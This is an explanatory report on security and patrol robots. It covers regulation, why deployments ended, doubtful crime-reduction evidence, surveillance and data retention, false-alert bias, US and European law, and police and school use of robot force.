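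The regulation excludes machinery "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes". On that wording, the exclusion depends on what the robot was designed for, not who buys it. The regulation should therefore still cover an ordinary commercial robot that a police force rents, but not a model built only for police work. For people walking past, the distinction is odd, because both robots could weigh the same and patrol the same square.

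Using AI can subject a robot to stricter checks. According to Nemko's *EU Machinery Regulation*, an independent body must assess a machine if an AI system performs a safety function in it. Software that recognises a child in the robot's path and triggers the brakes would presumably count. Software that decides whether a man is loitering probably wouldn't, because a mistake would send a guard to him needlessly rather than cause a collision.

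### If somebody else takes control

A patrol robot has wheels, cameras, a loudspeaker and a permanent data link, so someone who broke into its control system might be able to drive it, watch through its cameras or speak to people in its owner's name. An intruder could do more damage by suppressing the robot's alerts, because the guard would keep relying on it without knowing that it no longer reported threats.

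Autonomy can both reduce and increase this risk. A robot that steers itself can reject remote driving commands, which gives an intruder fewer ways to misuse it. But if its software also filters out most alerts before a human sees them, an intruder who altered the filter could hide a break-in. The physical danger is easier to limit if engineers design the speed limit and the obstacle stop so that no network command can override them.

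The new EU regulation includes cybersecurity requirements under the heading of "protection against corruption". Nemko reports that by late 2025 several industry associations had asked for these requirements to be delayed. In the United States, by contrast, the Federal Communications Commission banned imports of foreign-made mobile robots, according to 404 Media. Officials cited national security, because the robots can carry out surveillance. The ban may keep out hostile manufacturers, but it does not address poorly secured robots made in the United States.

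None of the failures described here involved hacking. So far, the attackers on record have mostly used their hands.

### Why so many deployments ended

Proof News, a nonprofit outlet that worked with 404 Media, found that at least 13 of 21 patrol robot deployments had ended. By August 2026, it had contacted contract holders and searched news articles. Knightscope had the most contracts and most of the cancellations.

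The list is incomplete. NBC News' *Security robots expand across U.S.* (2021) reported that Knightscope alone had 52 robots with 23 clients at the end of 2020. Journalists can most easily trace contracts that made the news, and a robot that patrols a warehouse for years without incident rarely gets coverage. The other eight deployments are not all known to be successes, because some clients did not reply.

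Knightscope told NBC News that it kept 85 per cent of its clients, which may be consistent with the count. If 85 per cent of clients renew each year, about 38 per cent are left after six years, and 8 out of 21 is also 38 per cent. Stephens did not define the 85 per cent figure, so this is only a possible reading, but it shows that a company could have a respectable renewal rate and still have many ended contracts.

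When New York's trial began, Mayor Eric Adams boasted that the robot cost less than the minimum wage. The police leased a K5 for a reported $9 an hour to patrol the Times Square subway station from midnight to 6 a.m. PopSci's *NYPD retires big, egg-shaped subway surveillance robot* reports that an officer often accompanied it, partly to prevent vandalism, so the city was paying for both a robot and a person. A security officer at the station said the police would "never let it do anything". The trial officially lasted nearly six months and reportedly cost $12,250, but the robot had been in storage since early December 2023. The city did not explain why the trial ended, and Knightscope objected to reports that the police had retired the robot for good.

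Dublin, Ohio, ran a longer trial. *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year* (Vugrincic, 2026) reports that a K5 patrolled a parking garage from 25 July 2025 until the city ended the programme on 12 May 2026. The robot identified no criminal incidents and helped with no arrests. *Ohio Gives Up On Robot Cop After 10 Months* (Prada, 2026) adds that it spotted nothing requiring a police response. Dublin had paid $128,080 for a year with two robots, one of which it never deployed. After an expected refund of $60,532, the trial cost $67,548, or about $230 per day of patrol.

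The robot may have found nothing because it missed crimes, because it deterred them, or because there were none to find. The last explanation is plausible because police recorded only 89 thefts from vehicles in all of Dublin in 2025, according to the City of Dublin's *Chief's Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026). If the garage normally had 1 per cent of those thefts, there would be about an even chance of none happening there during the trial, even without the robot.

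The table sorts seven of the endings by the reason that clients or reporters gave.

| Deployment | Ended | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Hayward, California: car park | 2020 | Cost: financial effects of the pandemic |
| Salem, Oregon: car park | 2026 | Cost: no further funding |
| San Antonio airport, Texas | 2024 | Performance: trouble with badges, communication and navigation |
| Dublin, Ohio: car park | 2026 | Performance: did not fully meet the city's needs |
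| New York police: robot dog | 2021 | Public objection |
| New York: subway station | 2024 | None |
| Tempe, Arizona: mixed-use campus | 2026 | None |

These categories overlap. Salem might have found the money for robots it considered indispensable, so citing "no funding" can be a polite way of saying that the robots did not perform well enough. Hayward is a better example of cost alone, because its chief information officer said the robot had navigated the garage successfully with few technical problems. At San Antonio airport, the robot failed to respond efficiently to door alarms, which combines poor navigation with a failure to bring help. After a month's test, the airport decided against a one-year, $21,000 lease.

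New York's police stopped using a robot dog after the public objected over surveillance, but two years later they brought several back for places too dangerous for officers and firefighters. People had objected to a particular use of the robot as much as to the robot itself.

### Did the robot reduce crime in Huntington Park?

The best-known evidence that patrol robots reduce crime also comes from Salt Lake Park. Knightscope's *What Happened in Huntington Park?* (2020) reproduces a police analysis that compared June to December 2018, before the robot arrived, with the same months of 2019.

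| Police record | 2018 | 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries of police activity | 277 | 249 | −10% |
| Crime or incident reports | 48 | 26 | −46% |
| Arrests | 11 | 14 | +27% |
| Citations | 120 | 38 | −68% |

The fall in reports from 48 to 26 is probably not just chance. If incidents happened independently and at an unchanged rate, a gap that large would occur in only about one in seventy comparisons. The rise in arrests could easily be chance, because only three more people were arrested. Nunez's *Can robots help keep us safe?*, Knightscope's paid article on National Geographic's website, gives both percentages without the underlying counts.

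Even if the fall was real, it may have had other causes, and the police did not compare the park with any similar place. The city had brought in the robot after residents complained about safety. Places tend to attract attention when problems are unusually bad, and then often improve by themselves. Construction of an aquatics centre also blocked part of the path, which kept the robot away from the north end of the park and could have kept some visitors away too.

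Before-and-after comparisons can be misleading. Thefts in Dublin fell by 27 per cent in 2025, the year the robot arrived, but they had fallen by 24 per cent the year before, and the robot guarded one garage for only the last five months of 2025. In Salem, the same kind of comparison would favour removing the robots, because complaints about the car park went "drastically down" after they left. A police sergeant said this might be due to new traffic-calming devices or to a lingering effect of the patrols.

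A comparison with similar parks would give a better estimate:

robot's effect = (26 / 48) ÷ (later reports / earlier reports in similar parks)

If reports in those parks fell by 30 per cent over the same period, the adjusted ratio would be 0.54 / 0.70, or about 0.77, so the robot would have reduced reports by 23 per cent rather than 46. With only 74 reports across the two periods, that reduction would be hard to distinguish from no effect.

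Changes in policing could also have affected the figures, since officers decide how many citations to write, and fewer visits from them would probably mean fewer recorded incidents. But the total number of police entries fell by only 10 per cent, so officers don't seem to have left the robot to patrol the park alone.

The police analysis describes the robot as "operating at full capacity" during this period. That is hard to reconcile with what Lozano told NBC News in 2019, when his department had neither the live video nor the emergency calls. If the robot prevented crime, it must have done so mainly by being seen. In 2021, Lozano said that the robot had led to few arrests and had been useful in cases of vandalism against the robot itself.

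Even if a robot deters crime at one site, it may only move that crime elsewhere. Stephens imagined a would-be offender thinking, "Let me go somewhere else." That would help the client but harm its neighbours, so a proper test would also count crimes in the surrounding streets.

Knightscope's other prominent example is a large apartment complex in Las Vegas, where the company credited its robot with a significant drop in 911 calls. But the landlord had introduced the robot as part of a broader programme against crime, and NBC Washington's *Security Robots Expand Across US, With Few Tangible Results* reports that police could not attribute the improvement to it. The landlord's spokeswoman had seen no dramatic change since the robot arrived, though she considered it a great tool.

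### What satisfied clients got

Some clients value their robots for reasons that crime statistics don't measure. The Pechanga casino in California had used six robots for three years when NBC News spoke to its head of public safety, Robert Krauss, in 2021. He said they had helped to identify panhandlers and other people the casino wanted to exclude. Video from one robot also prevented a possible lawsuit by a woman who had fallen and blamed the casino. Krauss didn't know how much crime the robots had prevented, but he expected to buy one or two more.

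Huntington Park also decided to keep its robot for another two years, in a 5 to 0 council vote reported by the trade site Rocking Robots. The snack bar worker there said he felt more comfortable walking to his car after a late shift. That comfort benefits him, but it would be dangerous if it led him to take risks he would otherwise avoid.

A robot can also record what fixed cameras miss. Knightscope's paid article says one of its robots did this during an assault on a corporate campus, and that the footage helped the prosecution. In Hayward, though, a man knocked over the robot in front of its own cameras, and nobody was arrested.

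Stephens told NBC News that nearly all clients want to keep the details of crime-related incidents private. This is believable, since few landlords want to publicize assaults on their property. The public record may therefore leave out some of the robots' successes, but buyers also have to take those successes on trust. Stephens also said, fairly, that nobody knows what would have happened without a robot. The same is true of human guards, whom clients seldom ask to prove that they reduce crime.

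Huntington Park paid $60,000 to $70,000 a year for its robot, about the basic salary of one of its police officers. For a robot that is on site all year, that is roughly $7 to $8 an hour, including charging time. Private guards in the United States earn about $40,000 a year on average, and covering every hour of the week takes more than four of them, at a cost of about $175,000 in pay alone. The robot is therefore much cheaper as a mobile camera that is on site around the clock. It is poor value for a client who needs somebody to break up a fight, or who already has to pay a guard to look after the robot.

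## Whom do security robots watch, and with what right?

Security robots watch everyone who comes near them, and few of those people are suspects or have agreed to be watched. A client may rent one as a cheap mobile camera, but it can also read number plates, pick up signals from phones and, under some contracts, recognise faces. American law leaves most private owners free to use these functions and restricts governments somewhat more, depending on the city. European law is stricter with both, especially about facial recognition.

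### What the robot records and who gets it

The K5 films in every direction at eye level. Knightscope also lists live audio, number-plate recognition, heat detection and "signal detection" among its features. Phones send out identifying codes, such as MAC addresses, when they look for wireless networks, and the robot can pick these up. A MAC address identifies a phone, not its owner, but an operator who records the same address on five nights knows that the same phone came back. This works less well with newer phones, which change the address regularly.

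Police in Huntington Park told the city council that the robot could "differentiate between a harmless passer-by and potential criminal", according to MuckRock's *Huntington Park's new “RoboCop” stores pedestrians' faces, scans license plates*. It could compare faces, plates and phones with a "blacklist" and alert the police to a match. But a match shows only that somebody put that person on the list. The robot would miss a thief nobody had listed and would flag someone listed by mistake each time they passed.

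The city's documents did not explain how officers would choose whom to list. Brown (2019), in *Knightscope Contracts/Communications*, also asked for training material on using and sharing the data, including any legal standard officers had to meet before doing so. The city replied that no such document existed, but it supplied its general policy on video surveillance.

These records show what the city bought, though some of it may not have worked. *What the Watchbot Sees*, a summary of documents that the technology site OneZero obtained, describes police watching the cameras remotely and downloading data through an app. But the police chief told NBC News in 2019 that his department could not see the live video.

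Operators differ considerably in how long they keep the data. The table draws on that summary, Knightscope's *Privacy Policy* and two New York Police Department (NYPD) policies, *Situational Awareness Cameras* (2023) and *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026).

| Robot | Data | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Knightscope robots, current policy | Raw video on the robot | At most 30 days |
| Knightscope robots, current policy | Clips linked to alerts | Life of the contract |
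| Knightscope robots, current policy | Logs with customer data | At least one year |
| K5 in Huntington Park | Data the robot collected | Two weeks |
| K5 in the New York subway | Video | 30 days, or longer as evidence |
| New York's robot dog | Live video and sound | Not kept |

The rule for alert clips matters more than the 30-day limit because it also applies to false alarms. Knightscope announced that Huntington Park has renewed its contract for a sixth year. Under the current policy, a clip from a false alarm in the first week of such a contract could still be in storage in the sixth year.

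New York's 30-day retention period likewise applied only to footage that no investigator wanted. Police could move relevant video into a case file, which they must keep for at least five years after a misdemeanour case closes, 25 years for most felonies and permanently for a homicide. They keep the file for at least five years even if the investigation finds that an adult committed no offence.

The police could share the robot's footage with prosecutors, who would pass it to the defence. They could also share it with other agencies, though not for immigration enforcement. Private operators can share data with the police too. 404 Media reported that the robots in a city car park in Salem, Oregon, recorded number plates, photographed vehicles that broke the rules and shared data with officers. Knightscope states that it does not sell personal information, but it may share such information with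 cloud providers and other contractors, or when the law requires.

Knightscope's policy offers people access to their data and, in some circumstances, deletion, but it defines "you" as the company's clients. A woman whom the robot films on her way to a shop isn't a client, and probably doesn't know which company to write to.

### What a moving camera adds

A robot can look where fixed cameras can't. Knightscope cites this as one use of "Optimus Crime", a K5 that has patrolled a multi-storey car park for a San Francisco property firm since 2019. Guariglia (2021), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes a similar point as a criticism in *Police Robots Are Not a Selfie Opportunity*. He notes that even blanket camera coverage could not follow a suspect into every corner of public space.

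A robot can only be in one place at a time. If it completes a circuit every 20 minutes and sees each spot for one minute, it watches each one for 5 per cent of the time. A fixed camera is therefore better for recording who uses a particular door, while the robot is better for getting a closer look at somebody who is already there.

That closer look also affects the person more. Someone who dislikes the cameras on one street can often take another, as Marcu and colleagues point out, but a patrol robot can come to them. Turning away or covering their face may make them look more suspicious. Brian Hofer of the privacy group Secure Justice told 404 Media that such robots amount to a surveillance system that is "impossible to hide from". That is an exaggeration for a shopper, who can leave when one machine approaches at walking pace, but it is closer to the truth for a person whose tent is on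 the robot's route.

People may also be less guarded with a robot than with other equipment. Marcu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a humanoid robot collected more data from participants than a kiosk asking for the same data, and the participants showed little or no concern. The patrol robot outside San Francisco's animal shelter had pictures of cats and dogs on its body.

### Seventeen people and five photographs

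The interviews by Marcu and colleagues show how people weigh being watched against feeling safe. The researchers recruited through social media for a study of "robots used in public places", leaving out the word "security" to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views about it. They interviewed nine men, seven women and one non-binary person, and paid each $25. The edited photographs showed a K5 in an airport, a shopping mall, a grocery store, a playground and a residential neighbourhood. The researchers asked directly about privacy only at the end, so that participants could raise the subject themselves.

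Participants accepted surveillance more readily in places where they already expected it or saw a particular danger, such as airports, shops and crowded concerts. They were less comfortable with a robot in a residential street. One participant thought a robot at a playground could protect children during the day, but suspected that at night it would be there to report homeless people sleeping on the benches.

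Some women said they would feel safer with a robot than with a male guard in a dark car park. One explained that a machine "doesn't have any intentions". Another thought a robot less likely to grope her during a search. The comparison leaves out the guard who may be watching through the robot's cameras, although a guard in a control room can't follow a woman to her car.

One participant, a woman with a foreign accent who worried about being attacked, said she cared more about her safety than about who had information on her. Others also accepted less privacy for more safety, but Marcu and colleagues report facial recognition as the exception, because participants feared that operators could use it to identify people who had committed no crime. Still, one participant thought it was understandable at concerts given past violence there, although she was shocked to learn from the news that a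 concert she attended had scanned the audience's faces for matches with criminal records. She said it would be "a little bit much" on her own campus.

Participants also disagreed about who should control the robots. Some distrusted the police or immigration officers, while others thought companies were worse because a private operator answers to whoever pays it. Many were unsure how much the robot decided for itself and wanted to know in advance. Marcu and colleagues suggest telling the public about the operators as well. That would help people worried about who controls the robot, but not those afraid its software will make a mistake.

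The robot made a place seem more dangerous to some participants, who assumed that nobody would pay for one unless something had happened there. If many people think this way, robots could give poor neighbourhoods a worse reputation whether or not they deter crime.

None of the 17 participants was Black or over 64, and 13 had at least a bachelor's degree. The interviews took place in the summer and autumn of 2020, during large protests against police violence. One participant feared that somebody could program a robot to target Black people, and others worried more generally about racial profiling and biased software. The interviews are good evidence of the kinds of concerns people have, but not of how common each concern is, particularly among the people police already watch most.

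### A hundred false alerts

As in the earlier example of a street with few threats, good detection software can be wrong about almost everyone it flags. Suppose 10,000 people walk past a robot, and 5 of them are involved in a real incident. The software detects 90 per cent of real incidents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else:

true alerts = 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

false alerts = 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100

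Only about one alert in 23 is genuine. For half the alerts to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.045 per cent, or about one false alarm for every 2,200 innocent people.

A false alert intrudes on an innocent person even if a guard dismisses it in seconds. Somebody has looked at a live picture of her, the robot may have driven up to her, and the company may store the clip for years. If the guard doesn't dismiss the alert, the police may come, and Guariglia warns that calling the police on someone can be deadly.

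These errors may also be spread unevenly. Suppose the software was trained mostly on footage of one group, and it wrongly flags 0.75 per cent of the 8,000 passers-by in that group but 2 per cent of the other 2,000. That makes 60 false alerts in the larger group and 40 in the smaller. The smaller group makes up one-fifth of the passers-by but receives two-fifths of the false alerts. The maker could still truthfully advertise an overall rate of 1 per cent, so a buyer would have to ask for the rates by group to discover the difference.

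Facial recognition makes this problem especially serious. *Under the Watchful, Unblinking Eye*, a legal commentary in Harvard's JOLT Digest, notes that studies have found higher error rates for women and Black people. It adds that such systems were "34% more likely" to misidentify a darker-skinned woman than a lighter-skinned man. That figure closely resembles one from *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, but their figure was a gap of 34 percentage points, and they tested software that classifies people's sex from a photograph, not software that identifies them. The study shows that face software can work much worse for some groups, but not how often a patrol robot would mistake one person for another.

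The list of wanted people can be skewed too. If police arrest Black people more often for minor offences, a list built from arrest photographs will contain a disproportionate number of Black faces. An innocent Black passer-by is then more likely to resemble someone on it, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone.

Software can flag people for being homeless even when it correctly detects what they are doing. The student project at Carnegie Mellon treats lying down and loitering as anomalies. A woman who sleeps outdoors does both every night because she has no private place to do them. More accurate cameras would only detect this behavior more reliably.

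How often someone faces these risks depends on the patrol route. If the robot raises a false alert on 1 per cent of passes, a resident who passes it twice a day for 30 days has about a 45 per cent chance of at least one (1 − 0.99⁶⁰), assuming the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a resident whose limp or shopping trolley triggers a false alert one day is likely to trigger another the next. A few residents might therefore be flagged constantly, while most are never flagged.

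A robot's patrol records can also make its existing route seem justified. If two streets have the same number of incidents but the robot spends three times as long on one, it will record about three times as many there. A manager who plans the next route from those records would send the robot there even more. The manager can avoid this by comparing incidents per hour of patrol, but that won't correct for software that treats poverty as suspicious.

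### An animal shelter and its neighbours

In November 2017, the San Francisco SPCA, an animal welfare charity, began using a K5 in its car park and on the pavements around its building. According to Business Times' *Security robot that deterred homeless encampments in the Mission gets rebuke* (2017), the charity's president, Jennifer Scarlett, said it did so because staff had to deal with discarded needles and car break-ins, and tents blocked the pavement. After the robot arrived, the tents disappeared and there were fewer break-ins, though Scarlett said it wasn't clear that the robot was the cause.

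The neighbours disagreed about the robot. According to The Guardian's *Big Brother on wheels?* (2017), John Alvarado, who had been camping beside the shelter, called it "the anti-homeless robot" and moved his tent half a block. Lexi Evans saw police officers come to it and suspected that it was watching her group for them. But TJ Thornton, who lived in a tent across the street, liked its whistling and thought it relieved homeless people of having to guard parked cars. Somebody else put a tarpaulin over it, knocked it down and smeared barbecue sauce on its sensors.

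The shelter and Knightscope both denied that they had meant to move homeless people away, but Scarlett had told the Business Times that she found the robot "much easier to navigate than an encampment". Some people did move because of the robot, and The Guardian reported that Evans's group ended up outside another business.

The city intervened because the robot was using the pavement without a permit, and threatened a fine of up to $1,000 a day. It did not object to the surveillance. The shelter first restricted the robot to its own car park, where the city's order did not apply, and gave it up only after receiving hundreds of hostile messages. *San Francisco Security Robot Fired After Public Outcry* (Morris, 2017) quotes the shelter's promise to seek "a more fully informed, consensus-oriented, local approach".

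### New York's robot dog

New York's police acquired a Spot robot in December 2020 and called it Digidog. They wanted it to inspect dangerous places before officers went in, and said it was cheaper than their older robots. They used it only a few times, including at a hostage situation in the Bronx and in a public housing building in Manhattan, according to Scientific American's *The NYPD’s Robot Dog Was a Really Bad Idea*.

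A video of a New York police robot dog in the Bronx spread widely in February 2021. Connecticut Public's *'Creepy' Robot Dog Loses Job With New York Police Department* (2021) reported that Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called it a "robotic surveillance ground drone" and asked why poor communities didn't get such advanced technology for schools and housing instead. The police ended the contract, worth about $94,000, on 22 April. They complained to WABC that the robot had become a target of "bad information and cheap sound bites" (*NYPD's 'Digidog' returned, 'put down' after viral outrage*, 2021).

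They had a point about what the robot recorded. An officer drove it, and the policy that covered it, NYPD's *Situational Awareness Cameras* (2021), stated that the department did not keep video or sound from such cameras. The robot gathered much less data than the K5 that later patrolled the subway. But most objections were about the police budget and whose neighbourhoods the police were testing the robot in, so explaining its data practices better would not have answered them.

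The police brought Digidog back in 2023. Their February 2026 policy bans its use for surveillance, routine patrol or crowd control, and bans using facial recognition with it. A trained operator must stay at the scene and control it throughout. These limits are much clearer than what the public had in 2020, but the department set them itself and can revise them.

### Smokers and bicycles in Singapore

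Singapore's government used a patrol robot to watch for minor misconduct. For three weeks from 5 September 2021, a robot named Xavier drove itself through Toa Payoh Central, a busy town centre. According to HTX (2021), the government technology agency that developed it with a research partner, Xavier looked for smoking in prohibited areas, illegal hawking, badly parked bicycles, motorised vehicles on footpaths and gatherings of more than five people, which pandemic rules then banned. It sent all-round video to a command centre and displayed messages about the rules.

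The agencies wanted fewer officers on foot patrol. One official said that watching for illegal hawkers takes many staff because hawkers may appear anywhere on the island. Wray (2021), in *Robots monitor for ‘undesirable behaviour’ in Singapore*, reported that critics warned of risks to civil liberties and of making digital surveillance seem normal.

Software can judge these behaviours more easily than it can judge whether someone is suspicious. The Star's *Autonomous robots to weed out ‘undesirable social behaviours’ in Singapore* (2021) describes a system that recognises a smoker's posture and the outline of the cigarette. The system can still be wrong, for instance when six strangers wait near the same crossing, but an officer can check the video against a written rule.

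A bigger worry is how easily new offences can be added. Once the robot, the cameras and the command centre are in place, watching for a sixth behaviour may need little more than new software. The limit of five people was an emergency measure, but the same function could later count people at a protest. Publishing a list of permitted uses and requiring a public decision before each addition would guard against this better than a promise about the current software.

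### The street, the mall and the office

In the United States, the right to film and the right to exclude depend largely on who owns the ground. Local and state laws vary, but the usual position is this:

| Place | Filming | Excluding people | Room to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street | Almost anyone may film what is in plain view | Police need a legal reason; a private operator has no such right | Little, except by taking another route |
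| Mall | The owner may film shared areas | The owner may, but not on grounds such as race | Shop elsewhere |
| Office | The employer may film most work areas, but not toilets | The employer or landlord may | Very little without risking one's job |

Nobody in the table really consents, if consent means being asked and being able to refuse without loss. The office worker comes closest on paper because she may have signed a surveillance policy, but she is the least free to refuse. Laws often restrict sound recording more tightly than pictures. California, for example, requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it, which matters for a robot that stops beside two people in a corridor.

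Many places look public but belong to a company. At a mixed-use campus in Tempe, Arizona, a robot told a visitor, Adam Pioth, to "leave the premises", and he posted a video of himself outwitting it. He told 404 Media that he visited the robots often and that they later stopped shouting that he was trespassing. Someone used to treating such a place as a public street could reasonably be unsure whether the order was lawful.

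Facial recognition would make exclusion much easier to enforce. Madison Square Garden Entertainment used it to keep people on an "exclusion list" out of its New York venues, as JOLT Digest notes. A robot could check every visitor against thousands of banned faces, far more than the twenty a guard might remember. With a list that large, people need a way to find out that they are on it and to challenge a mistake.

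### American rules

The United States has no general federal law on surveillance by robots, so the main limits come from states and cities. *What the Watchbot Sees* describes facial recognition as illegal in San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, but those bans apply to city bodies, not to private businesses such as malls. Portland, Oregon, also bans private businesses from using the technology in places open to the public. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting face scans.

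New York's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act of 2020 mainly requires disclosure. Police must publish a draft policy at least 90 days before they use a new surveillance technology, according to NYPD's *POST Act*, but they may use an addendum when they enhance an existing one. They treated the K5 subway robot as an enhancement and added it to the policy for "situational awareness cameras" on 11 April 2023. The other cameras in that policy were for emergencies and recorded nothing. The robot patrolled every night and stored video for a month, so police had to write repeated exceptions for it into the policy. JOLT Digest argues that the police should have let the public comment first.

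The city's inspector general for the police, OIG-NYPD, objected that grouping Digidog with these cameras undermined the law. It also found that the police had not disclosed enough about who could access data from technologies including the K5, or how long they kept it, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Findings on DigiDog and other surveillance technologies from 2023 report* (2025).

The city council then tightened the law with Local Law 56 of 2025, which requires a separate policy for each distinct technology and requires each policy to name every outside body that receives the data, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 480* (2024). The police published revised policies on 4 February 2026. One policy now covers Digidog and two other remote-controlled robots, and NYPD's *Situational Awareness Cameras* (2026) no longer lists a patrol robot among the cameras in use.

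The 2023 policy stated that the subway robot did not use facial recognition. But Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, quoted in JOLT Digest, said that no binding policy banned the police from running the robot's images through facial recognition software. A ban on facial recognition by the robot is of limited use unless it also covers what officers do with the recordings.

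San Diego reviews surveillance technology before its police use it, but the police can dispute which tools need review. In December 2025 they signed a contract for Flock Nova, a platform that combines data from number-plate readers, video, emergency calls and police records. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the police said that Nova was exempt from review, that they had never used it and that they no longer planned to. A city that reviews only a patrol robot would miss that a platform like Nova could turn the robot's separate sightings of a car into a record of the owner's movements.

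### European rules

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has barred police from using live facial recognition to identify people at a distance in publicly accessible places, with a few exceptions. These include finding a kidnapping victim, preventing an imminent terrorist attack and locating a suspect in certain serious crimes. National law must permit any such use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it beforehand. A privately owned mall counts as publicly accessible, so the restriction also applies to a police robot inside one.

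The ban covers law enforcement and those acting on its behalf. If a mall wants to recognise shoppers for its own purposes, the main obstacle is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It gives special protection to biometric data used to identify people, so a mall would usually need each person's explicit consent, which it could hardly get from everyone who walks past a robot. The AI Act treats identification from recorded video as high-risk but does not ban it outright. The gap that Cahn described in New York is therefore narrower in Europe, but it still exists.

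Ordinary video is easier to justify. Under the GDPR, a private operator can rely on a legitimate interest such as preventing theft, if people's rights don't outweigh it. The operator must tell people about the filming, delete the video when it is no longer needed and normally give people a copy of their data on request. Police work falls under a separate EU directive. Telling people is harder with a robot than with a fixed camera, because somebody who meets the robot halfway along a street won't see a sign at one entrance. A notice on the robot helps only if they can read it before the camera films them.

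The K5 may rarely have to follow these rules, since Knightscope's *Website Privacy Policy* states that the company does not offer services to individuals in the EU. A robot like Singapore's Xavier would have to comply with data protection law if it were used in Europe, but the ban on live identification would not stop it from detecting smokers or counting a crowd without identifying anyone.

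## Should a security robot be allowed to use force?

There is a good case for letting a security robot block an attacker's way, and a narrower one for letting a person fire a weapon from it in a rare emergency. The case for letting the robot itself decide to use force is weak. Police in the United States have used robots to corner and gas people, and once to kill, but officers controlled the robot every time. No police or private security robot appears to have decided by itself to use force against a person.

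### From blocking to killing

| Kind of force | Who decides | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| An unarmed robot blocks the way | Usually a remote operator | Massachusetts police cornered a hostage-taker in 2024 |
| A less-lethal device, such as gas or a stun gun | A remote person | Albuquerque police gassed a motel room in 2014 |
| A lethal device | A remote person | Dallas police killed a gunman in 2016 |
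| Force that the robot selects | Software | None in police or security work; possibly in war |

In the Massachusetts case, a man in Hyannis had taken his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers. Kelly reports that police sent in a Spot to corner him, then used tear gas. In Albuquerque, a man with a gun had barricaded himself in the room, and the gas forced him out, according to an opinion article republished by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Private operators have used milder force. *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense* (Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues, 2023) mentions a security robot that sprayed water at loiterers outside an American bar in 2008.

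The fictional robot in the checkpoint film selects force on its own when it dazzles a man. The nearest real case is a military drone, the autonomous Turkish Kargu-2, which Cooney and colleagues note may have killed soldiers in Libya in 2020.

These categories overlap. Police call stun guns less-lethal because they seldom kill, but *Policing Police Robots* (Joh, 2016) reports at least 48 deaths in 2015 in incidents where American police used Tasers. A city that permits only less-lethal robots should therefore expect some deaths if it uses them often. Software could also select a mild form of force, such as blocking somebody's way.

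### Dallas and San Francisco

In July 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers in Dallas and wounded several more. During the standoff that followed, police killed him by detonating a pound of C4 explosive attached to a Remotec F-5, a bomb-disposal robot that could make no decisions of its own. Joh describes this as the first time American police deliberately used a robot armed with deadly force.

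A commentary from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, argued that setting off the bomb was legally no different from a sniper pulling a trigger. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, also accepts that remote lethal force can be constitutional but warns against adopting it widely. The sniper comparison holds for who made the decision but less well for the weapon, because an explosion injures anyone nearby, while a rifle shot usually hits one person.

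A draft San Francisco policy of November 2022 would have allowed robots as "a deadly force option" when lives were in imminent danger and that danger outweighed any other option for force, according to Robophilosophy's *About Robots in Policing*. The city had not previously approved or prohibited robot force. Its Board of Supervisors approved the policy (Har and Lauer, 2022, *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'*) but reversed its decision that December.

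The reversal settled little outside San Francisco, and it left open the hard question of improvised armed robots. Dallas police made theirs from a bomb-disposal robot and explosives. A city that bans buying armed robots but keeps that equipment could do the same, unless it also bans using it as a weapon.

The robot makers' 2022 pledge has the same weakness. Six companies, including Boston Dynamics, promised not to arm their general-purpose robots. Ghost Robotics, which did not sign, has built a rifle-carrying robot dog and marketed it to the military, according to the ACLU of South Dakota. Buyers can also add weapons themselves. In 2022, the Russian military displayed a robot dog with a rocket-propelled grenade on its back, based on a machine from the Chinese company Unitree. Boston Dynamics requires police customers to explain how they will use Spot before it ships one. But Beryl Lipton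 of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) told Kelly that the public cannot rely on a company's goodwill, and pointed out that gun makers don't write the rules on how people use guns.

### Few rules, and drones in schools

American law has few rules specifically about armed police robots. In June, Guariglia (2026), in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, complained of the lack of substantial regulation. On 30 November, Guariglia (2026), in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, was still explaining what a ban should contain. A New York lawmaker has proposed banning armed police robots. North Dakota's legislature, by contrast, amended a 2015 bill that would have prohibited arming police drones, so that the final version allowed less-lethal weapons.

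The Policing Project, based at New York University's law school, recommends a moratorium on both lethal and less-lethal robot force. Its model rules would prohibit police from arming a robot, using one in a way likely to injure someone, or physically threatening anyone with one. The rules would cover improvised bombs as well as factory-fitted guns. A separate rule would prohibit police robots from deliberately obstructing people, except to protect them during search and rescue or keep them away from a hazard.

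The rule on obstruction is sensible for ordinary patrols. A 180 kg robot parked across a doorway can detain somebody as effectively as a guard, and the person inside may have done nothing. But the exceptions don't clearly cover cornering a man who is holding a knife to his mother. Another exception, for an imminent threat to somebody else's life, would permit that without letting a mall's robot trap a suspected shoplifter.

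Most patrol robots work for private owners, who generally have less authority to use force than police. Courts have long restricted spring guns, which fire at intruders who trip a wire. According to Cooney and colleagues, Joh has argued elsewhere that security robots are different because a robot could tell a deadly threat from petty crime or an innocent mistake. But a robot that cannot do this reliably shares the spring gun's main fault, because it may also use force against people who pose no such threat.

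The newest less-lethal products are drones for schools. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026) reports that at least nine schools in Florida, Georgia and Colorado were to have them this school year. They are made by a company in Austin, Texas, known as both Mithril Defense and Campus Guardian Angel. When a teacher presses a panic button, a pilot in Austin flies the drones out of boxes in the hallways, aiming to reach the attacker within 15 seconds. In Central Florida Public Media's *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters* (2025), chief executive Justin Marston said the pilot first sounds a siren and orders the person to drop the gun and surrender, then uses pepper spray.

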